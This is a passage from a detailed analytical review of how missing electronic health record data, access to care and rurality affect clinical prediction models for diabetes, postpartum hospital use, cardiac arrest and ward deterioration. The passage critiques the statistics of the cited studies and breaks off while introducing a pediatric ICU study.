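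*Concordance Between Survey and Electronic Health Record Data* used the opposite standard, judging patients' answers about medical conditions against their EHRs in a COVID-19 cohort. Agreement varied widely between conditions, with no clear pattern. Neither source is complete, then, and combining them will usually find more illness than either one alone. Mistakes by patients would bias the comparison between access groups only if one group made more of them than the other.

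A survey also misses diseases that patients don't know they have. Ruth, the invented patient with undiagnosed diabetes, would answer "no" to the question about diabetes, and her record would show no diabetes either. The 29 conditions are therefore evidence of diagnoses that clinicians made but the EHR lacks. They don't measure how many diseases went undiagnosed, which may be the larger problem for people who put off care.

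### A model of new diabetes

To test whether these gaps affect predictions, Zink and colleagues built a model to predict who would develop type 2 diabetes within two years. They used 52,046 participants who had no diabetes diagnosis in their EHR when they filled in the health survey. The predictors came from the two years before the survey and included recorded conditions, laboratory results, vital signs, the number of procedures and medications, age, gender, race and ethnicity. The label was a diabetes diagnosis in the EHR during the two years after the survey, and 0.6% of participants had one.

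The better of two methods, a logistic regression with a penalty that removes weak predictors, had an AUC of 0.754 (95% confidence interval 0.726 to 0.783). The researchers then chose the threshold that maximized the sum of sensitivity and specificity (the share of people without the outcome whom the model leaves unflagged). At that threshold, sensitivity was 66.4% for people with standard care, 58.2% for those with cost-constrained care and 57.0% for those with delayed care.

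The AUC was also lower for the two low-access groups, but not significantly so. If fewer recorded conditions lower the predicted risks of a whole group, fewer of its cases reach the shared threshold, but its AUC can stay about the same. Its specificity should also be higher. In the preprint, the gap was 9.4 points in sensitivity and 3.6 points in balanced accuracy, which is the average of sensitivity and specificity. If both figures describe delayed care, specificity was indeed about 2 points higher for that group.

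Age is another possible cause, besides missing data. In the diabetes sample, people with delayed care were 45 on average and those with standard care were 58. Diabetes becomes more common with age, so a model that uses age will usually give a younger person a lower risk. Some younger people who developed diabetes may have fallen below the threshold even with complete records. Comparing people of the same age would help separate the two explanations.

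### The number of cases behind the gap

The preprint gives confidence intervals for sensitivity such as 56.3% to 57.7% for delayed care. If these intervals are meant to cover sampling error, they are too narrow for the number of people who developed diabetes, which was about 312 in the whole sample (an incidence of 0.6% among 52,046 people).

Only these cases provide information about sensitivity. The usual approximate 95% interval for a share *p* among *n* people is

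*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

About 0.7% of the 18,626 people with delayed care, or 130 people, developed diabetes. With *p* = 0.570, the margin is 8.5 points in each direction for *n* = 130 and 0.7 points for *n* = 18,626. The smaller margin matches the printed interval, so the researchers seem to have used the size of the whole group instead of the number of diabetes cases.

| | Standard care | Cost-constrained care | Delayed care |
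|---|---|---|---|
| People | 23,705 | 22,822 | 18,626 |
| Approximate cases of diabetes | 142 | 160 | 130 |
| Sensitivity | 66.4% | 58.2% | 57.0% |
| Printed 95% interval | 65.9–67.0% | 57.6–58.9% | 56.3–57.7% |
| 95% interval based on cases | 58.6–74.2% | 50.6–65.8% | 48.5–65.5% |

The cases in the table add up to more than 312 because the two low-access groups overlap. The counts are approximate because the preprint rounds incidence to one decimal place, but rounding makes little difference to the widths.

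By this calculation, the 9.4-point gap between standard and delayed care has an interval from about −2 to 21 points. The data are consistent with a model that works equally well for both groups and with one that misses far more cases among people who delay care. Incomplete records would produce a gap in this direction, but the study does not establish that the gap is real.

The label also counts undiagnosed people like Ruth as free of diabetes, and a larger sample would not reduce the uncertainty this creates. Zink and colleagues say they could not check the labels, which may be less accurate for people with low access to care. The true gap could be wider or narrower than the measured one, depending on how many undiagnosed people in each group the model flags.

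### Why an access indicator did little

The researchers tried two remedies. In one, they gave the model an input showing whether each person had standard care. The AUC did not change, though sensitivity and balanced accuracy rose slightly for people with delayed care. In the other, they added the conditions people had reported in the survey. Sensitivity for cost-constrained care then rose from 58.2% to 69.4%, and the gaps between the groups shrank greatly or disappeared.

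An access indicator does little to improve a model's predictions because it has the same value for everyone in a group. In a logistic regression without interaction terms, it multiplies each of those people's odds by the same number. Suppose Ruth and her neighbour both delay care and both have a predicted diabetes risk of 0.5%. Ruth also has high blood pressure, which a hospital in another network diagnosed years ago, and her neighbour does not. If delayed care multiplies the odds of diabetes by 1.16, both risks rise to 0.58%, and the model still can't distinguish the two women. If high blood pressure multiplies the odds by 2.2 and Ruth reports hers in a survey, her risk rises to about 1.1% before any adjustment for access, while her neighbour's stays at 0.5%.

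Recorded diabetes incidence was 0.6% for people with standard care and 0.7% for people with low access, so on average the indicator also gave the model little basis for predicting higher risk in the low-access group. If delayed care led to both more diabetes and more missed diagnoses, the two effects would partly cancel out in the recorded incidence.

Stephanie Teeple's dissertation, *Missingness and Equity of Clinical Model Predictive Performance*, found a worse result for a related method, missingness indicators, which mark whether a value was recorded. In a model for directing palliative care at one hospital, they produced the widest racial disparities of the methods compared and would have directed more care to white patients.

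### Whether self-reports really improved the prediction

The statistical evidence is stronger for the gain from self-reports than for the gap between groups, because both versions of the model made predictions for the same people. Among roughly 160 cases with cost-constrained care, the share the model flagged rose from 58.2% to 69.4%, or from about 93 cases to 111. Chance would be a very unlikely explanation if the model gained 18 cases and lost none, but a plausible one if it gained 60 and lost 42. The preprint does not give the number of cases that changed in each direction. The AUC for this group also rose, but not significantly, so part of the gain may come from a change of threshold.

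A more serious concern is that some participants may have reported on the survey that they already had diabetes. Zink and colleagues excluded people with a diabetes diagnosis in their EHR, but they do not mention excluding those who reported one. They then added "all self-reported conditions" to the model, and type 2 diabetes was on the survey. A man might have learned of his diabetes at a hospital outside All of Us, and his enrolling clinic might have entered the code a year after the survey. He would count as a new case, and his survey answer would be a very strong predictor, but the model would be predicting when a known disease would appear in his record.

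Such people could outnumber the participants with a new diagnosis. After adjustment for age, between 7.7% and 12.5% of participants in each of the three access groups reported type 2 diabetes. If a tenth of those participants had no diagnosis in their EHR, they would make up about 1% of the cohort, compared with the 0.6% who had a new diagnosis. They would also be more common among people with low access, where self-reports helped most. Repeating the analysis without anyone who reported diabetes at the start would show how much of the gain remains.

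Clinics would have to collect the questionnaire answers. Zink and colleagues point out that most clinical settings lack this kind of information, and suggest looking for signs of poor access in clinical notes and visit histories instead. A questionnaire is a fairly simple way to recover diagnoses from a closed hospital or a separate network, but it doesn't help with people who never come to the clinic unless someone sends it to their homes.

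### From poor access to rural life

Zink and colleagues measured access, but their preprint does not give the share of participants who lived in rural areas. Yang and colleagues classified participants' homes by commuting code, but their table of participants covers only age, gender, race and ethnicity. They got the home addresses from an internal All of Us resource that most researchers cannot use, so an outside team would find it difficult to repeat the diabetes study by rurality.

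Yang and colleagues compared the amount of activity in each person's EHR with the amount in that person's claims. After they adjusted for age, income, insurance, illness and other factors, participants in small towns, and especially those in larger rural towns, had fuller EHRs relative to their claims than people in city centres. This complicates the expectation that rural records are more fragmented. The researchers suggest that city residents have more places to get care and so spread it over more systems. A rural participant who relies on one health system might have most of her history in one place.

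But an EHR can be fuller than the claims and still be incomplete. People without insurance showed the same pattern, most likely because their care seldom produces a claim. The claims supplier's coverage also varies by region and type of insurance, which could make rural claims look thin. If Ruth puts off a visit for five months, the visit is missing from both sources, so the comparison between them does not change.

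The connection between delayed care and missing diagnoses does carry over to rural patients. A rural person who skips visits because of cost or transport probably has gaps like those of an All of Us participant who does the same. The sizes of the gaps do not carry over, because the low-access groups include city residents who felt nervous about seeing a doctor or could not take time off work, and because All of Us is a sample of volunteers. Most of the volunteers' records come from the organizations where they enrolled, so people with no regular source of care are probably scarce in the data. The effect on them could be larger than anything the study measured.

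### Changing the record on purpose

In the All of Us data, people with poor access to care differ from the rest in age, illness and much else. A researcher can isolate the effect of missing data by deleting entries from the records of a single set of patients, so that any change in the model's performance comes from the deletions. Unlike with natural gaps, the researcher knows the missing values, and can delete more or less to see how quickly performance falls. The researcher can also train a model on labels with some diagnoses deleted, then check its predictions against the original labels.

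The weakness of such an experiment is that the researcher decides which data go missing. *Moving Beyond Medical Statistics*, a systematic review, found that 29 of 46 reports on handling missing data had used data that were missing completely at random, a pattern that rarely occurs in real records. Random deletion usually understates how much information is lost. Suppose diabetes leaves three traces in a record: a diagnosis, an insulin prescription and a blood sugar result. A patient who never sees a doctor has none of them. But if each trace has an independent 50% chance of deletion, all three disappear for only 12.5% of patients, and a model can often infer the disease in the others from what is left.

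In *Mining for Equitable Health*, Getzen, Ungar and colleagues (2022) started with intensive-care records, which are unusually detailed, and deleted different amounts of data to imitate different levels of access to care. They used a medical knowledge graph, a map of related diagnoses, drugs and tests, to choose which events to delete together. In their experiments, missing data harmed disease prediction more for groups that tend to have less access to care, and the harm was greater when the knowledge graph guided the deletions than when they were random.

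In an interview with Penn LDI, Getzen and her colleague Qi Long said that the effect was worse for Black patients than for white patients, with strong disparities in models predicting high blood pressure and diabetes. If the researchers removed more data from some patients than from others, that choice explains part of any such difference. The experiment is better at showing how much harm a given gap in the data can do than how large the gaps are in practice. Intensive-care patients are also an extreme group, and all of them had reached a hospital.

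A second experiment filled gaps in the data instead of creating them. *Exploring the impact of missingness on racial disparities in predictive performance* (Teeple, Smith and colleagues, 2023) studied a version of TriageGO, a model that helps emergency departments decide who needs care first. One of its inputs is the problem list, the part of the EHR where clinicians record a patient's current and past conditions. The data covered 61,782 visits to Johns Hopkins Hospital, and in more than a third of them the list was empty when the patient arrived.

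The researchers trained the model on the lists as they stood at arrival. They then tested it twice on the same visits, once with the arrival list and once with the fuller list from the end of the visit. With the fuller list, the AUC rose by 0.027 to 0.058 across the three predicted outcomes and both racial groups. The largest gains were for hospital admission.

| Predicting admission | Black patients | Non-Hispanic white patients |
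|---|---|---|
| AUC, arrival list | 0.773 | 0.741 |
| AUC, fuller list | 0.830 | 0.799 |
| Sensitivity, arrival list | 58.3% | 61.5% |
| Sensitivity, fuller list | 72.7% | 77.4% |
| False positive rate, arrival list | 19.9% | 26.4% |
| False positive rate, fuller list | 22.6% | 31.6% |

The gains in AUC and sensitivity did not differ significantly by race. Changes in some other measures differed slightly and were mostly larger for white patients. Teeple and colleagues concluded that gaps in the problem list were unlikely to cause large racial disparities in this model.

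These gains may overstate the value of a complete history. Some conditions began after the patient arrived, so the fuller list includes information nobody could have had at triage. Teeple and colleagues repeated the test without updating the entries for sepsis and acute kidney injury, two conditions that often start in hospital, and the results held. But admitted patients also stay longer and see more clinicians, who have more time to add old conditions to the list. A long list can therefore result from admission, which would inflate the model's apparent accuracy in predicting it.

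The small difference by race is also hard to interpret, because the repair worked better for white patients. The share of visits with an empty list fell from 36% to 20% for white patients and from 36% to 24% for Black patients. Black patients were more likely to leave without being seen and to go home from the emergency department, so clinicians had fewer chances to update these patients' lists. The experiment could measure the effect of a gap only if someone later filled it.

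Teeple and colleagues suggest that white patients may have started with more missing history because more of them had travelled or been transferred from outside the area. A rural patient who arrives by transfer could easily have an empty list of conditions at the receiving hospital and a long one at their home hospital. The study did not compare patients by where they lived. Its method would suit that comparison if the researchers could fill in the list from the home hospital's records, although those would contain only conditions that clinicians had found before the transfer.

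## Emergency visits as predictor and outcome: a postpartum model

A clinical prediction model can use emergency department (ED) visits as a predictor, since people who have needed urgent care before may need it again, or as the outcome it predicts. In both cases, the developer has to know why people go to the ED, and the reasons may differ in a county with few clinics.

### ED reliance

Researchers use ED reliance to measure how far a person depends on emergency care. It is the share of all outpatient visits that take place in an ED:

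ED reliance = ED visits / (ED visits + other outpatient visits)

A value above 0.33, or more than about one ED visit for every two visits elsewhere, usually counts as high. The cut-off comes from Eric Kroner and colleagues' study of 8,823 children, described in HealthDay's *Emergency Room Reliance Examined in Adolescents*. They wanted to know whether children who often went to the ED lacked primary care. *Comorbidity, Pain, Utilization, and Psychosocial Outcomes in Older versus Younger Sickle Cell* applied the same cut-off to adults.

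The ratio and a simple count of ED visits identify different people. *Measures of ED Utilization in a National Cohort of Children* (2020) compared the two in 5.4 million children and adolescents on Medicaid. About 18% had high ED reliance, but only 7% had made three or more ED visits in the year. Most of those with high reliance had made one or two ED visits and few clinic visits. A ten-year-old with one check-up and one ED visit scores 0.5. An infant who attends all seven first-year check-ups would need four ED visits to pass the cut-off (the study gives the number as three, but 3 out of 10 is only 0.30).

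High ED reliance can therefore be a sign of missing clinic visits, which makes it useful for finding sparse records. But when a person has only ED visits, the measure can't distinguish one visit from ten, because both score 1.0. A person who gets no care has no score, because the formula divides by zero.

The study also found that children without chronic disease had 45% higher odds of high reliance on the ED than children with complex chronic disease. The researchers identified chronic disease from diagnosis codes and acknowledge that children with more visits have more chances to receive a code. Some of the highly reliant children classified as having no chronic disease may have had conditions that no clinician had recorded.

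### Rural and urban visit rates

Rural Americans use emergency departments more than urban Americans do. *Emergency department visits among rural and urban older adults* (Gettel, Kitchen and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed recent comparison, uses a national survey of Medicare members from 2016 to 2020.

| ED visits per 100 Medicare members a year | Rural | Urban |
|---|---|---|
| All visits | 59.2 | 43.2 |
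| Conditions that clinics can often manage, such as diabetes | 11.5 | 7.2 |
| Conditions that need emergency care, such as sepsis | 20.6 | 15.2 |

The relative gap was widest for conditions that clinics can often manage, where the rural rate was 60% higher. This is consistent with a shortage of clinics, which alone is unlikely to explain all the extra rural visits, because these conditions account for only 4.3 of the 16, while conditions that need emergency care account for 5.4. After adjustment for age, income, chronic illness and other factors, rural members had 49% higher odds of visiting an ED in a given year. The adjustment for illness was crude, covering only dementia and whether a person had two or more chronic conditions.

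*Emergency Department Visit Rates by Selected Characteristics* (Cairns, Ashman and Kang, 2022) reported 54 visits per 100 people of all ages outside metropolitan areas in 2019 and 45 inside them. The 2022 edition of CDC's *National Hospital Ambulatory Medical Care Survey* estimated 27.5 million visits by residents of nonmetropolitan counties but gave no rate. Dividing by the 46 million people who lived in those counties in 2020 gives about 60 visits per 100 people, but the sampling error is large enough that the true rate could be anywhere from about 36 to 84.

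It is less clear whether the gap is growing. The review *What Do We Know About Rural Mobile Health Clinics?* reports a disproportionate rise in rural ED use over the past decade, but Cairns and colleagues found no statistically significant change outside metropolitan areas between 2009 and 2019.

### What an emergency record contains

An ED record usually covers one problem on one day. It includes the patient's complaint, how urgent the triage nurse judged it to be, the tests and treatment, a diagnosis and where the patient went next. Continuing primary care adds information collected over years, including repeated blood pressure readings, screening results and a regularly updated list of long-term conditions. In the Johns Hopkins triage data, that list was empty at the start of more than a third of ED visits.

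ED records often lack even basic facts. In the 2022 survey, CDC found no race in 18.9% of the sampled records and no ethnicity in 14.6%. The time a patient waited to see a clinician was blank for 11% of visits. A survey of ED records can count gaps like these, in fields that an ED is supposed to fill in, but it can't count the blood pressure readings that a family doctor would have taken in the months between visits.

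Some evidence suggests that rural ED records are less complete than urban ones. *Emergency department utilization by persons with rheumatoid arthritis* compared 169,138 rural visits with 247,817 urban ones over eleven years. The triage level was unknown for 10.3% of rural visits and 3.3% of urban visits. The median rural visit lasted 94 minutes and the median urban visit 205 minutes, so rural staff probably had less time to take a history.

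The same study suggests that rural and urban patients often go to the ED for different reasons. Staff classed 30.2% of rural visits as non-urgent, compared with 10.6% of urban visits, and admitted 9.4% of rural patients and 17.8% of urban patients. Rural visits were also more likely to fall between 8 a.m. and 4 p.m., when clinics are usually open. The study covers one disease and ends in 2018, so its percentages may not apply to other patients. Still, an analyst who knew only that a patient in these records had one ED visit would have good reason to interpret it differently for rural and urban patients.

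In some isolated communities, nearly all of a person's record may come from the ED and its hospital. CHQPR notes that the local hospital is often the only place to get laboratory tests or scans, and sometimes the main source of primary care.

### One visit in the New York equation

A model of hospital use after childbirth shows how much a past ED visit can affect a prediction. Researchers built it from births in New York City, and many of them later tested it in two southern states. *Validation of a prediction model for postpartum hospital use in geographic contexts* (Glazer, Lindley and colleagues, 2026) reports that test and gives the full equation. The outcome is at least one ED visit or hospital admission within 30 days of going home after the birth. A hospital could use the prediction to decide which mothers should get extra follow-up, such as a nurse's call or home blood pressure monitoring.

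The model is a logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each of the patient's characteristics and converts the total into a probability *p*. With most of its terms left out, the equation is:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = −3.8345 + 0.6232 × (ED visit or admission during pregnancy) + 0.4519 × (Medicaid) + 0.4696 × (caesarean) + …

Each characteristic in brackets equals 1 if the patient has it and 0 if not. The weight for an ED visit or admission during pregnancy is the largest in the equation. It exceeds the weight for a life-threatening complication of pregnancy or birth (0.4235) and is almost three times the weight for preeclampsia (0.2173), a dangerous form of high blood pressure in pregnancy.

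If every other term is zero, a patient without a visit has a total of −3.8345, which converts to a risk of 2.1%. A visit raises the total to −3.2113 and the risk to 3.9%. The same weight adds more percentage points when the patient's risk is higher before the visit is counted.

| Predicted risk of hospital use within 30 days | No ED visit or admission in pregnancy | ED visit or admission in pregnancy |
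|---|---|---|
| All other terms at zero | 2.1% | 3.9% |
| Medicaid and a caesarean | 5.2% | 9.2% |

Three hypothetical women have Medicaid and give birth by caesarean. Nina lives in New York City and sees a midwife every two weeks. She goes to the ED during pregnancy because of sudden, severe headaches. Joanne lives in a rural county and goes to the ED during pregnancy with a mild urinary infection because the nearest clinic has no appointment for three weeks. Carla has the same headaches as Nina but stays at home because she lives ninety minutes from an ED. The model assigns 9.2% to Nina and Joanne and 5.2% to Carla, although Carla may be as ill as Nina and Joanne is only mildly ill.

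This reading of the weight is an inference, because Glazer and colleagues did not test whether a prenatal emergency visit reflects illness in some places and a lack of clinics in others. The figures on non-urgent rural visits make this reading plausible, but they come from other patients.

The model could rank women well even if the inference is right. Joanne will probably find it no easier to get a clinic appointment after the birth, so she may well return to the ED. If she does, the model will have predicted her hospital use correctly. The shortage of clinics affects both the predictor and the outcome. A good AUC therefore shows that the model can rank women by their chance of going to hospital, which is not quite the same as ranking them by illness.

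### The test in South Carolina and Florida

Glazer and colleagues linked birth certificates to hospital records for births from 2016 to 2019. They first applied the New York City model unchanged. They then updated it in three steps: a new intercept, new weights for all predictors, and two added predictors for driving distance to the delivery hospital and rural residence.

| | New York City | South Carolina | Florida |
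|---|---|---|---|
| Births | 145,464 | 183,836 | 696,963 |
| Hospital use within 30 days | 5.7% | 7.4% | 7.2% |
| AUC, original model | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Calibration slope, original model | not given | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| AUC, new intercept | – | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| AUC, new intercept and weights | – | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| AUC, distance and rurality added | – | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| **Rural residents** | | | |
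| Births | not assessed | 25,958 | 22,813 |
| Hospital use within 30 days | not assessed | 8.9% | 9.0% |
| AUC, original model | not assessed | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| AUC, new intercept and weights | not assessed | 0.66 | 0.68 |

The original model ranked women by risk moderately well in the new states, about as well as it had in New York City. But its predicted risks were too high, especially for the women it placed at greatest risk. The new intercept corrected most of this overestimation, and the new weights improved calibration slightly more.

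Changing only the intercept could also correct predictions that were too spread out. A new intercept multiplies every patient's odds by the same amount. If that amount is 0.6, a predicted risk of 20% falls to 13% and one of 5% falls to 3%, so the gap between them shrinks from 15 points to 10. The patients' order stays the same, which is why the AUC did not change.

The overestimate is harder to explain, because women in both states went to hospital more often than women in New York City, and a model from a place where the outcome is rarer would normally predict too few cases. Some risk factors were more common in the new states. Obesity, for example, affected 33% of the women in South Carolina compared with 17% in New York City. But fewer women in the new states had Medicaid, and that smaller share lowers the predictions. Putting each state's averages into the published equation, with an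 allowance for variation between patients and an assumed 2% rate of severe complications, gives an average predicted risk of roughly 6% in both states, which is below the observed rates. The same calculation for New York City gives 5.7%, which matches the observed rate.

The equation and the averages therefore do not explain the overestimate. Glazer and colleagues list differences in how the datasets measure the predictors as one of four general causes of poor calibration, and such differences seem a plausible cause here. The updating works whatever the cause, because it fits the model to each state's recorded outcomes.

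### Missing predictors and missing values

Neither state's data included depression during pregnancy, one of the original predictors, and South Carolina's also lacked another, the Apgar score, a quick rating of a newborn's condition. The researchers left the missing terms out of the calculation, which has the same effect as assuming that no woman had depression, although 13% did in New York City. The omission cannot explain the overestimate, because both terms raise a patient's predicted risk and leaving them out lowers it. Leaving out depression also has little effect, since it multiplies the odds of hospital use by only 1.10.

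Other values were missing for only some women. Important data were incomplete for 2.9% of births in South Carolina and 16.0% in Florida. Most of the Florida gaps were in the start date of prenatal care (missing for 11.0%) or the mother's body mass index (5.0%). Yet every Florida birth has a weight category in the paper's table of characteristics. The researchers must have filled in the missing values or assigned them to a default category, but they do not explain which in the main text.

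The choice matters most for body weight. If women with no recorded weight were classed as "normal", some with severe obesity were scored without a coefficient of 0.5346, which lowered their predicted odds by about 40%. The coefficient for prenatal care is only 0.0682, so a wrong guess changes the odds by 7%. A missing entry for prenatal care may still be a warning sign, because a woman who had none may also have nobody who can say when it began.

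### Results for rural residents

In both states, the original model's AUC was 0.03 lower for rural residents than for the state as a whole. New weights recovered a little of that difference. The AUC was also lower for other groups in South Carolina, at 0.64 for women on Medicaid and 0.63 for Black women. One reason may be that women within each of these groups resemble each other more than they resemble the rest of the state. For example, the Medicaid term cannot help rank women who all have Medicaid.

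The study defined rural narrowly. It counted micropolitan counties, those around smaller towns, as urban, whereas Gettel and colleagues counted people in such areas as rural. This partly explains why only 3.3% of the Florida births were rural.

Such a small share makes it hard to judge whether adding rurality improved calibration. The paper's main text reports calibration for each state as a whole, not for rural residents. Suppose the updated Florida model predicted an average risk of 7% for rural women instead of the 9% who went to hospital. That would be a serious error for them, but it would change the state's average predicted risk by less than 0.07 percentage points. So the finding that distance and rurality "did not meaningfully change" calibration is good evidence about Florida as a whole but weak evidence about its rural women.

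The AUC is not much help here either. Like the access indicator in the All of Us model, a rural term cannot improve the ranking among rural women. Driving distance could, but the researchers measured it from the woman's postal area to the hospital where she gave birth. A woman who bypassed her local hospital to deliver in a city appears remote, even though she might use an ED five minutes away after the birth. When the researchers had an algorithm choose the predictors from scratch, it selected driving time in both states, but the AUC stayed the same.

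### Illness that never reaches a hospital

The outcome in this model is positive only if a woman gets to a hospital. If Carla develops a fever after the birth and recovers slowly at home, her outcome is 0, the same as for a woman who felt well. It would also be 0 if she died at home without an ED visit or admission. According to Glazer and colleagues, more than half of maternal deaths occur after the birth.

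Distance from an ED can hide illness, and a lack of clinics can exaggerate it by sending women with minor problems to the ED. Suppose two rural counties each have 1,000 births and 60 mothers who become seriously ill. The first county has an ED but no clinic, and 55 of the seriously ill women reach the ED, along with 45 women whose problems a clinic could have handled. The second has a clinic, but its nearest ED is ninety minutes away, and only 35 of the seriously ill women and five others reach the ED.

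| | ED but no clinic | Clinic but distant ED |
|---|---|---|
| Births | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Women seriously ill | 60 | 60 |
| Ill women who reach a hospital | 55 | 35 |
| Other women who go to the ED | 45 | 5 |
| Recorded hospital use | 10% | 4% |

A perfectly calibrated model would predict 10% in the first county and 4% in the second. A program that used it to choose mothers for extra support would send most of the help to the first county, even though the second has just as many ill women and 25 of them received no hospital care. A single rural indicator would not correct this, because it gives both counties the same adjustment. In a state with both kinds of county, the effects could cancel out and rurality could appear not to matter.

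Rural women in both states used hospitals more than average, so reliance on the ED may be the more common pattern there. But an average cannot show how many women stayed away. CHQPR estimates that closures since 2015 have left more than 4 million Americans in communities without an emergency room.

Glazer and colleagues point out that they could not identify visits to obstetric triage units, where hospitals assess urgent pregnancy-related problems, so they may have missed some women who sought care.

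Separating admissions from ED visits would help a little, since a hospital is unlikely to admit someone with a minor problem, but it would not find women like Carla. To find them, a researcher would need to contact a sample of mothers at home, whether or not they had used a hospital.

### A model that rurality did improve

Lee, Bender and colleagues (2026) reached a different result about location in their German study of cardiac arrest, *Spatial heterogeneity in risk-adjusted return of spontaneous circulation*. They examined a score that predicts whether a patient's pulse will return during resuscitation. Registries use the score to compare ambulance services whose patients differ. Its eight predictors include age, heart rhythm and whether a bystander gave CPR.

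The researchers used 145,780 cardiac arrests from 2014 to 2023, fitting the models on 80% and testing them on the rest. With the original predictors, the score predicted too many recoveries in non-urban areas and, for some patients, too few in cities. The researchers then added a term for location, divided into cities of 500,000 people or more, smaller cities, and non-urban areas. The non-urban term multiplied the odds of recovery by 0.84 relative to the largest cities, so a patient with a 50% chance of recovery in one of those cities would have about a 46% chance in a non-urban area. With this term added, the predictions for non-urban areas closely matched the observed results.

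The improvement barely showed in the overall measures. The AUC rose from 0.735 to 0.737, and the calibration slope for all patients was 0.97 with or without the new term. Lee and colleagues found the benefit because they checked calibration separately by type of place. The same check for rural women in Florida and South Carolina might also show a benefit, or confirm that there is none.

The German model also has a more reliable outcome measure. Ambulance crews record whether a pulse returns in the patients they try to resuscitate, so the record does not depend on the patient travelling to a hospital. A lower rural rate of pulse return is therefore more likely to reflect a real difference in recovery.

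The German result is limited because its "non-urban" category included suburbs and towns, which the registry data did not distinguish from the countryside. The new term also improved predictions less in regions with better data, so part of its effect may come from differences in data quality.

### When rurality belongs in a model

Adding a rural term to an ordinary logistic regression makes the average predicted risk for rural patients equal their recorded rate in the data used to fit it. This corrects a real error if clinicians or crews record the outcome equally well everywhere, but if rural patients are ill and undiagnosed, it makes the model underestimate their illness, as in the earlier spending and diabetes examples. For postpartum hospital use, the error could be in either direction.

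The model's purpose also matters. A rural term can help compare ambulance services that work under different conditions more fairly, but it also lowers the standard for all non-urban services. If they share a fault, such as slow dispatch, the term absorbs it and each service appears to perform as expected. Lee and colleagues say that the adjustment should not excuse poor performance, and describe the type of place as a proxy for local conditions, not a cause.

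When a direct measure of those conditions is available, it is usually better than a rural label. Either travel time to the nearest ED or the wait for a clinic appointment would distinguish the two invented counties. In the postpartum model, a developer could also let the weight of a prenatal ED visit vary with access to a clinic. If the visit predicted later admissions much more strongly where clinics were plentiful than where they were scarce, that would support the idea that Nina and Joanne went to the ED for different reasons. The two states recorded 4,365 rural women with postpartum hospital use, which is probably enough for a first attempt.

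## Tests that were never done: handling missing laboratory values

Informative missingness affects even patients who reach a hospital. Lactate, for example, often rises when tissues lack oxygen, and doctors measure it when they suspect sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. A missing lactate result can mean that the patient looked well or that the laboratory was closed.

### What a missing test meant at Duke

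In *Incorporating informatively collected laboratory data from EHR in clinical prediction models*, Sun, Engelhard and colleagues (2024) studied an early warning score at Duke University Hospital, a 957-bed teaching hospital in North Carolina. Nurse managers check the score at 8 a.m. and 8 p.m. to find ward patients who may deteriorate in the next 12 hours. Deterioration meant moving from a general ward to intensive care, or dying on the ward, within a week of admission. It occurred in 5,011 of 105,198 adult admissions from 2014 to 2016.

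The researchers divided the stays into 870,869 blocks of 12 hours and examined twelve laboratory measures. Five routine measures, such as potassium and white cell count, were missing about half the time. The other seven, which included lactate, troponin (a sign of heart damage) and several blood gas measures, were missing about 90% of the time. Clinicians ordered these seven much more often for patients who deteriorated.

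| Tested at least once | Did not deteriorate | Deteriorated | Relative rate, adjusted for length of stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arterial pH | 11.8% | 52.9% | 5.00 |
| Arterial oxygen | 15.8% | 70.8% | 4.97 |
| Lactate | 14.5% | 40.0% | 2.96 |
| Troponin | 10.4% | 19.1% | 1.90 |

These rates imply that about 12% of patients with a lactate test deteriorated, compared with 3.4% of those without one. A model could therefore learn a good deal just from whether the test was ordered.

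The table may exaggerate how well a test order predicts deterioration. It counts tests at any point in the stay, so some may have followed the first signs of deterioration. Of the patients who deteriorated, 51% had come in for elective care, compared with 29% of the others. Some of the transfers in the first group may have followed planned surgery, during which staff often measure arterial blood gases anyway.

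### Ways to handle a gap

Suppose a ward patient has no lactate result tonight but had one of 1.9 yesterday. The main methods for handling the missing value differ in what they give the model.

| Method | What the model receives | What the method assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Complete cases | Nothing, because the analyst drops the patient | Patients with full records can stand in for the rest |
| Mean imputation | The average result of tested patients | Untested patients are close to that average |
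| Normal-value imputation | 1.35, the middle of Duke's normal range | Clinicians skip the test only when the result would be normal |
| Last value carried forward | 1.9 | The patient has not changed since yesterday |
| Regression imputation | One estimate based on the patient's other data | The data are missing at random |
| Multiple imputation | Several plausible values | The data are missing at random |
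| Missingness indicator | A marker for "not tested", plus a placeholder value | A missing test will mean the same thing wherever the model is used |
| Pattern submodels | No lactate, because a separate model covers patients without it | Each pattern of gaps has enough patients and keeps its meaning |
| Models that accept gaps | A blank | Depends on the model, but blanks often work like an indicator |

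Complete-case analysis would have discarded most of the Duke data. Only about one patient in ten ever had a venous pH result, so no more than that could have had all twelve measures.

Multiple imputation predicts each incomplete variable from the others, then draws a plausible value for every gap. It repeats the draws to make several completed datasets. The analyst fits the prediction model to each one and combines the results. Researchers value the method because the spread between datasets reflects their uncertainty about the missing values. It is harder to use at the bedside, where the hospital needs an answer for one patient within seconds. Imputation during development also often uses the patient's outcome, which nobody knows yet at the bedside.

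Some models based on decision trees need no imputation. A tree might separate patients with lactate above 2.0 from those below it, and send patients without a result to whichever side gives the smaller error in the training data. If most untested patients in the training data were well, the tree will tend to predict a lower risk for patients without a result.

### Which methods worked best at Duke

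Sun and colleagues tried several of these methods with three kinds of model. With only age, sex and race as inputs, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.640, a simple neural network 0.715, and a network that processes the 12-hour blocks in sequence 0.732. Adding the laboratory measures generally improved all three.

Imputation that assumed data were missing at random did worst in every model. The two models that process one block at a time did best when the last value was carried forward and any remaining gaps were filled with normal values. The sequential network did best when "unknown" was its own category, alongside low, normal and high, or when the network learned a numerical code for a missing test. Carrying values forward made the category method significantly worse in that network, perhaps because it hid when clinicians had chosen to test.

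The successful methods either preserve the information that a test is missing or assume that the patient was healthy. That assumption worked at Duke, where the researchers tested their models on other patients from the same hospital and years. Abu Hussein, Pradhan and colleagues (2025), in *Potential source of bias in AI models*, argue that filling gaps with normal values probably introduces bias. Both can be right, because a method can rank one hospital's patients well and still understate risk where doctors skip tests for reasons other than good health. The Duke comparison used only the AUC, so it does not show how accurate the predicted risks were.

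### Frequent measurements in a children's intensive care unit

In *Methods for Addressing Missingness in Electronic Health Record Data*, Digitale, Franzon and colleagues (2025) compared methods for handling missing values in cases where they knew the true values. They used records of 886 children on ventilators in intensive care at the University of California, San Francisco, covering 1,220 intubations between 2013 and 2023. They divided these into 50,187 four-hour windows. About 18% of the values were missing.

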